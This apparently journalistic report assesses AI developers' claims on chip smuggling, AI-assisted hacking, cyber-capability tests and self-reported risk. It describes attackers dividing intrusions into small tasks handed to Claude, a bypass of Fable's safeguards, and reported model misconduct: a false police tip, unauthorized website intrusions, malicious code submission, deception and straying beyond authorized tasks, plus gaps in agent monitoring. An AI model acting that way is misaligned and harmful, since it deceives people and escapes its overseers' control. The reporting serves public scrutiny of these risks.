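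Federal prosecutors later charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. These are charges, not convictions, but they allege smuggling on a much larger scale than chips hidden in suitcases or lobster crates. Anthropic also cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies may not sell to China.

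Anthropic was closer to the truth about smuggling than Nvidia was, but its paper blurs the distinction between smuggling chips and renting access to them. Anthropic describes Chinese access to chips as "illicit and evasive", and includes American chips that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly use in South-East Asian data centres. Yet Anthropic explains in the same paper that current export law covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. Officials would need different measures for smugglers and for companies that rent computers abroad.

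Nvidia's self-interest doesn't make all its arguments wrong. Ding, who doesn't sell chips, also fears that export controls will push China to build an independent chip industry. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still produces very few good ones. Huawei's small share of computing power supports that reply for now, but it can't show what China will make in ten years.

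On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Officials would have learned much more from this admission in May 2025. By December 2026, prosecutors had long since brought the Supermicro case, and a denial would have been hard to sustain.

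## How have developers' warnings about dangerous capabilities held up?

AI developers warned that their models would soon be able to break into computer networks, and they were largely right. They have been slower to publish their evidence, and their claims about who will use this ability and how much damage will follow are much harder to check.

### The 2025 hacking campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a product that lets its model write and run programs. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it blamed the activity on a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

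The hackers had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

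Anthropic also reported the campaign's limits, which a company that only wanted to cause alarm could have left out. The hackers got into only "a handful" of about 30 targets. Claude's results included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check them. Most of the tools were free programs that security testers already use.

Anthropic's claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work attracted the most attention. The full report gives this figure as a share of "tactical operations", but a shorter post on Anthropic's website gives it as a share of "the campaign", which sounds like more. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that the hardest part was building the hackers' software, and that people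 had done it. Counting that labour would presumably lower the AI's share. Anthropic also wrote in the post that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Security researchers objected mainly that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", such as internet addresses and file signatures, which other organizations can use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Reports on hacking often include these. Kevin Beaumont, who also challenged the MIT ransomware paper, complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack quoted a security consultant whose verdict was "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that the US government had recently published detailed indicators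 for other Chinese espionage, so it was possible to release such details.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. That helped defenders in that group, but not small organizations outside it or legislators who wanted a second opinion. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had actually sped up.

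One criticism was weaker because it mistook Claude's reported share of the labour for a success rate. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that Dan Tentler, co-founder of a security company, asked why Claude gave the hackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time when it so often frustrated everyone else. In fact, most of the break-ins failed.

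The public evidence against China was at most suggestive. Anthropic said that the hackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese groups, that the targets would have interested Chinese intelligence, and that the operators kept Chinese office hours and holidays. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. MITRE, which catalogues hacking campaigns, lists the group as probably Chinese, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and adds little independent support.

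### Was it regulatory capture?

After the report appeared, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies asking for them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes the full reply, in which he accused these people of using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". The Decoder noted that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

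Anthropic's requests to Congress only partly fit the charge. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security a month after the report. He asked for three immediate steps: faster government testing of models, more sharing of threat intelligence, and more AI tools for defenders. None was a limit on open models. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reports that the company has lobbied for restrictions on open models. Anthropic's chief executive says it has never sought to ban them as a category.

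Graham also urged Congress to keep advanced chips away from China, arguing that with enough of them China could train its own hacking models, whose attacks would be harder to detect. That may well be true, but it is a different threat from the one Anthropic found. Export controls would not have stopped this campaign, because the hackers were using an American company's model.

House rules require witnesses to disclose federal contracts related to the subject of a hearing. On the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), Graham described his subject as AI-enabled hacking and the Chinese campaign, and reported that Anthropic had no related federal contracts. Yet the company's Pentagon award from five months earlier covered work on anticipating hostile uses of AI. Graham told the committee that federal agencies used Claude, so Anthropic was hardly hiding its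 government business. The form lets witnesses judge which contracts are related, and Anthropic may have thought the award was a separate matter.

### Later evidence of AI-assisted hacking

Security companies have since found other hackers working in a similar way, which makes Anthropic's account more believable but doesn't confirm the details of the 2025 campaign. In June 2026 Hunt.io, which sells tools for tracking hackers' servers, found a folder that suspected Chinese hackers had left open to the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the folder's 2,431 files, which included logs of Claude Code running the hackers' tools while a Chinese model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, did the reasoning. The hackers had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two companies in Taiwan. Hunt.io published the addresses and file signatures, which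 Anthropic had not done for its own case.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, examined an automated hacking agent that ran mainly on DeepSeek and had accidentally exposed its files. Anthropic would probably have little or no record of such attacks.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on December 2025 to August 2026, says that the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Suspected Russian spies used AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Security firms' reports have the same limitation. ShinyHunters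 was also stealing data on a large scale before it used AI, and nobody has measured how much less it would have stolen without Claude.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company said the model was a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access to the model, including up to $100 million in free use, so that they could fix flaws in their own software first.

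LeCun, who had by then left Meta, was again dismissive. He replied "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" to a post by AISLE, an AI security company, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. AISLE had said that small, cheap models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. AISLE sells a rival way of finding flaws, and by June it claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. Recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is also usually easier than discovering it in a large program.

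The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used public evidence to assess Mythos's ability to exploit flaws separately from its ability to find them. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests and estimated that Mythos was some seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching,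 and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The version of Mythos that Glasswing companies received was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. Some sceptics noted that the two models did about equally well, which was a fair point about an early version of Mythos. The Decoder reported that they were level within the margin of error in one set of British tests. Epoch AI found that some comparisons had used the early version, and that others had used tests too easy to separate the two models.

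Test scores can't show whether Mythos was too dangerous to release. The release of GPT-5.5 didn't cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, after two months. Yet the delay may have been sensible if companies used it to repair their software. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

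Holding back a product costs a company sales, which makes its warning more credible than a press release. It was also good publicity for Anthropic, and the companies that got early access were valuable potential customers. But the political outcome was bad for Anthropic, especially if it had been trying to capture its regulator. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) credits Mythos with turning the Trump administration away from its hands-off approach to AI. In June, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the administration imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

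People with no model to sell sometimes made stronger claims than the company. Goldstein (2026) wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Mythos had created "the most powerful cyber weapon in history". British government testers had reached a far more limited conclusion two months earlier.

### The British tests

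The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute published the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the May results in a later post, and the December results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

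| Report (2026) | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
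| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The networks in the April and May tests were easy targets. The model started with network access, faced no defenders or security software, and was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

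Zero Energy was a harder test because it had stronger security controls and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now.

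Three conditions made the December test easier than a real attack. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what a hacker could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could do. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

The lack of a security team may matter most, because real hackers have to avoid being caught. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 per cent on tests of evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

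In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level it defines partly by the ability to attack hardened systems without human help. UK AISI later said that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular's result against fully hardened targets fits the definition less well, perhaps because the two evaluators had different defences in mind. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a company that wanted only to boast would have done better to claim a level just below Critical.

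### More flaws, but how much more harm?

A model that can break into a simulated network causes damage only when someone uses it against a real one. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security company, attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent.

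Even though the share is steady, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled along with the total. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers exploit, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025. But that number is a poor measure of harm, since hackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Many of the new discoveries also came from people trying to repair software, and finding a flaw makes software safer if someone fixes it in time.

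Glasswing has struggled with that last step. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which makes about 4 per cent fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it may gain if customers find the free ledger inadequate, but anyone can check its count against the ledger. The low figure weakens the argument that holding Mythos back gave defenders time to make their software safe. It doesn't show that the other reports were false alarms, because maintainers may have more reports than they can handle.

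The misuse Anthropic has reported also doesn't match the attention it drew to Mythos. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable. The hackers it caught were using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, less capable models that it sold to the general public. The restrictions on Mythos may have worked, the hackers may not have needed a more capable model, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

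### The forecasting record

Developers have also predicted AI progress in general fairly well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Company leaders expected slightly more progress than occurred, while AI experts expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) missed by the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated progress. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

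The leaders erred in the direction expected from their interests, but an official who had trusted the superforecasters instead would have been further from the truth. Company leaders see new models first and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which are advantages unrelated to honesty.

Those advantages don't help much in predicting harm. Even if a model can take over a network, predicting whether hackers will cause serious damage with it requires knowing who wants to attack, whether they can get the model, what risks they will accept and how quickly their victims can recover. A developer knows something about access to its own models and usually little about the rest. The missile engineers of the Hyland Panel had the same difficulty with Soviet leaders. Saade's question about why Chinese state hackers would choose Claude also concerns intentions, and Anthropic can't fully answer it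 from its records of what they typed.

Intelligence agencies know more about adversaries than AI developers do, and some share the developers' alarm. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. Their warning is not completely independent if they learned from the developers what the models could do.

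Mistaken predictions about damage are also harder to expose than mistaken predictions about capabilities. Test scores will show within months if a developer has overestimated its next model, but a developer that predicts a wave of attacks that never comes can credit its own precautions, as security firms do. Researchers could test that explanation for Mythos by comparing later attacks on software that Glasswing companies checked with later attacks on similar software that nobody checked.

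## Do developers understate the dangers of their own models?

Anthropic has slightly understated the dangers of its models at least once, on a question where a small difference mattered. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, read both the public report and a private version, and concluded in November that the public one had understated the acceleration. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, because they usually see only what a company publishes.

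### The August risk report

Anthropic periodically publishes an assessment of the risks from its own models. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers events up to 15 July and discusses how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Faster research is a danger because it leaves safety staff and regulators less time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this danger. Anthropic meets it when AI improves as much in one year as it otherwise would in two, and AI itself plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. It also meets the threshold if it only expects such a doubling. The company plans to respond by recording its critical development work, using AI to search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and testing its models more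 thoroughly.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report expressed less certainty that Anthropic was below the threshold. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording would have been equally true of a factor of 1.1. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

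METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the report's most important conclusion, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public report therefore gave a misleading idea of how close the call was. In the CESifo experiment, people with a conflict of interest preferred this kind of evasion to lying, though Anthropic's staff may have believed the true figure was lower.

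Confidentiality is a weak excuse for the wording. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review but left in the figure of 1.97, so the figure is unlikely to have been a valuable secret, unless it was more sensitive three months earlier.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February report on the same subject because the evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low, and because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim because of evidence that had emerged since. METR (2026) was more positive about Anthropic's separate report on whether one of its models might sabotage people's work, finding the evidence "generally clearly represented".

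### How METR made its own estimate

METR also estimated the acceleration itself. Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied data on computing power, hiring, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. The main public measure is an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards.

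| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A speed of 1.9 means that a year brought as much progress as 23 months had before. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the much wider range by changing its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

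METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause, and made a subjective guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be consistent with overall progress only doubling in speed. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers'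 work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

The calculation makes the poll more believable but does not confirm it. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and Cotra simplified by assuming that work and experiments matter equally. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted findings.

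METR has interests of its own. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions. All of these would tend to make METR lenient, which makes its criticism more credible. An organization that studies AI threats may also be inclined to find them, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

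### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the research, and forecasts for future models. As a result, METR could publish its conclusions but often could not publish its reasons for them.

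Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Either fear of a reckless race or a purely commercial motive could explain the redactions. Neither would prevent Anthropic from showing officials the evidence in private, and Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena it.

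Anthropic does not redact every criticism. It had the right to veto publication of a separate METR review of the August report's chapter on misalignment (AI models acting against their developers' intentions), but it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

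### Meeting the threshold

METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the versions of the filing and found that on 26 October the company warned it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic had presumably seen METR's conclusions by then, since it had the right to redact them.

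Anthropic wrote that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. But basing the decision on future models also spared Anthropic from conceding that its August report was wrong or that a product on sale was more dangerous than it had claimed. Cotra, reading the same policy and METR's public findings, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the redacted forecasts.

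A prospectus is an odd place to learn of such a decision, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The threat of shareholder lawsuits gave the company a strong reason to disclose it in the prospectus. Some investors may have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which would make acceleration a sign of success. He also thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down the danger "quite a lot". Goldstein, who had no inside access, makes a similar complaint about the company's public warnings on self-improving AI.

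Anthropic does not seem to have hidden the acceleration. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI that builds the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. The company had also published estimates of the speed-up in its assessments of new models, first of at least 1.5 and then of about 1.7. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Officials who relied on Anthropic's numbers would have been closer to METR's estimate than those who relied on Greenblatt's forecast.

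### Incidents that came to light late

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage. But they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026).

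Anthropic described this and other incidents publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Some involved US government agency websites. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

For part of the two months, Anthropic did not know about the tip, and for another part it may have known but not told the police. Only the second would be withholding information. The first is a failure of monitoring, but it also affects what a government hears, because a company can't include an incident in its risk assessment before noticing it. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and any incident Anthropic had not yet found was missing from it.

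That report describes other problems that had gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during one set of tests, three of which led to intrusions into real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice dangerous behaviour by its models when it had missed so much.

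Even organizations with nothing to sell can delay disclosure. Also in July, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by UK AISI. The institute found no evidence of real harm. Both it and Anthropic published their accounts in October.

OpenAI has had trouble with monitoring as well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. The exercise did not compare OpenAI's private findings with its public statements, so it can't show whether OpenAI understates risks.

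### Bad news that developers chose to give

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

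This looks like a warning against interest. OpenAI gave up a launch, reported bad news about its own product, and could have given a vaguer reason for the delay. But outsiders could not test the model, and OpenAI may have lost little, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also came a month after the House Democrats' letters about escaped AI agents, and a company under that pressure has more to lose by releasing a model that misbehaves. OpenAI now presents such delays as evidence of its care, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

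Anthropic's disclosures can be read in a similar way. It called Mythos 5's behaviour in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty", and in the August report it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

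Anthropic markets itself on safety, so candour probably helps its reputation even when the news is bad. This incentive doesn't make its disclosures less accurate, but it may affect which ones it makes, since disclosing a problem it has found and fixed makes the company look vigilant, while disclosing one it can't fix only frightens customers. The most convincing disclosure would therefore be of a serious, unsolved problem that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

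### Testimony from staff

Staff may know about omissions that outsiders can't detect from published documents. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026).

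Robinson's account deserves attention because few people knew more about how OpenAI wrote those reports. But a "broken" culture could mean many things, from rushed work to pressure to soften conclusions, and the term doesn't identify any false or missing statement. Robinson may have had other grievances, and OpenAI had an interest in denying the charge. Drafts showing that someone had removed or weakened a finding would be much stronger evidence than either side's statement. METR's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's report came closer to that kind of evidence than anything Robinson or OpenAI has said in public.

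### Is there a single pattern?

Anthropic put America further ahead of China than independent tests did, the opposite of what we would expect if developers consistently exaggerated other people's threats and minimized their own. Its warnings about hacking were largely right, and it applied them to its own models as well as to other people's. Sam Altman's unsupported story about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" fits that pattern, but one story from 2017 is weak evidence.

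The evidence that developers understate the dangers of their own models is better but comes mostly from one company. METR found fault with both of Anthropic's 2026 chapters on automated research, and in both, Anthropic had presented the evidence too reassuringly. If such errors were equally likely to go either way, both would be too reassuring a quarter of the time. The chapters are also not really independent tests, because the same company wrote both on the same subject.

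Two cases are too few to establish a pattern for Anthropic, let alone for Google, OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic's errors are known partly because it let METR read its private report. A developer that kept such a report private would have a cleaner public record even if it had understated the danger much more.

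## How has the United States separated advice from sales in defence?

Since the 1940s, the US armed forces have tried several forms of structural separation, meaning rules or arrangements that keep one organization from both giving advice and profiting from the resulting decision. Separation removed some conflicts of interest, but it also created advisers who depended on the armed forces for most of their work. The rules that followed mostly do not apply to the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers.

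### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

After the Second World War, General Hap Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on military problems. He helped start Project RAND, which studied intercontinental warfare and recommended ways to improve the country's air power. The project began inside Douglas Aircraft, which sold aircraft to the customer RAND was advising.

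According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers* (1984), the breadth and potential influence of the work raised concerns about conflicts of interest and how the arrangement looked. In 1948 the Air Force moved the project and its staff to a new nonprofit, the RAND Corporation, and Douglas accepted the move. The magazine does not mention any advice that Douglas had skewed, and the Air Force acted solely because of the company's position.

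RAND soon began giving the Air Force advice it had not requested. Asked to help choose overseas bases for bombers, RAND recommended keeping more of the bombers in the United States, and the Air Force agreed. But leaving Douglas had not made RAND independent of the Air Force, which still funded it and, during the missile gap, supplied its figures on Soviet missiles.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the hardware ban

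The Air Force's next big adviser helped assess a threat and then got the contract to direct the response. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had led the growth of Hughes Aircraft before starting their own company, which they expected to make semiconductors and computers for commercial customers. In an interview with NASA (1999), Ramo said that the secretary of the Air Force called them in during the company's first week to hear intelligence that the Soviet Union was well along in developing an ICBM. Both men joined a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann, which judged that the United States could build one if it organized the work in an exceptional way.

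In February 1954 the committee recommended a new group to direct the whole programme, and in September the Air Force gave that job to Ramo-Wooldridge. The interest of the company's two founders did not make the warning wrong, since the intelligence had come from other sources and the Soviet Union went on to fly an ICBM first.

Ramo-Wooldridge's job was to set the missile's basic design and specifications and coordinate the companies that built its parts. A small change to one part could make another company's work harder or easier, so Ramo-Wooldridge had a lot of influence over which companies did well. The Air Force therefore barred it from developing or producing the missile or any of its components. In August 1954 an Air Force study argued that Ramo-Wooldridge would be objective because it had no missiles to sell. The study appears in the history attached to the U.S. Air Force's *Report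 of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960).

At first the ban covered only Ramo-Wooldridge, even though its largest shareholder, Thompson Products, made missile components. In 1958 the two companies merged to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge (TRW), and the Air Force extended the ban to the whole company. A subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories (STL) took over directing the missile programme.

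In its 1960 report, the committee under Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology concluded that the arrangement had "worked extremely well" and praised how quickly the Thor and Atlas missiles had entered service. The programme's success doesn't show that the ban kept the advice honest, since the programme also had top priority, plenty of money and very good engineers. However, the committee did not identify any decision that STL had skewed.

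Contractors and members of Congress had other reasons to think the ban insufficient. STL saw the technical data of the companies it directed, and those companies expected to compete with it once the ban ended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) quotes a House committee's finding that STL's contractors "did not relish" its access to their data. A supplier that fears this has good reason to withhold information from the adviser, which makes the advice worse even if the adviser is honest.

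The House committee also found that Ramo-Wooldridge's executives knew the larger profits came from making hardware. Ramo's recollections support this. He told NASA that before Sputnik his board had approved his plan to buy land and start building facilities to make spacecraft, though he was speaking more than 40 years later and may have misremembered the dates. TRW did become an important maker of satellites. A company that directs missile development learns a great deal about what to build next, so an adviser banned from making one product still has an interest in related ones.

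### The Aerospace Corporation

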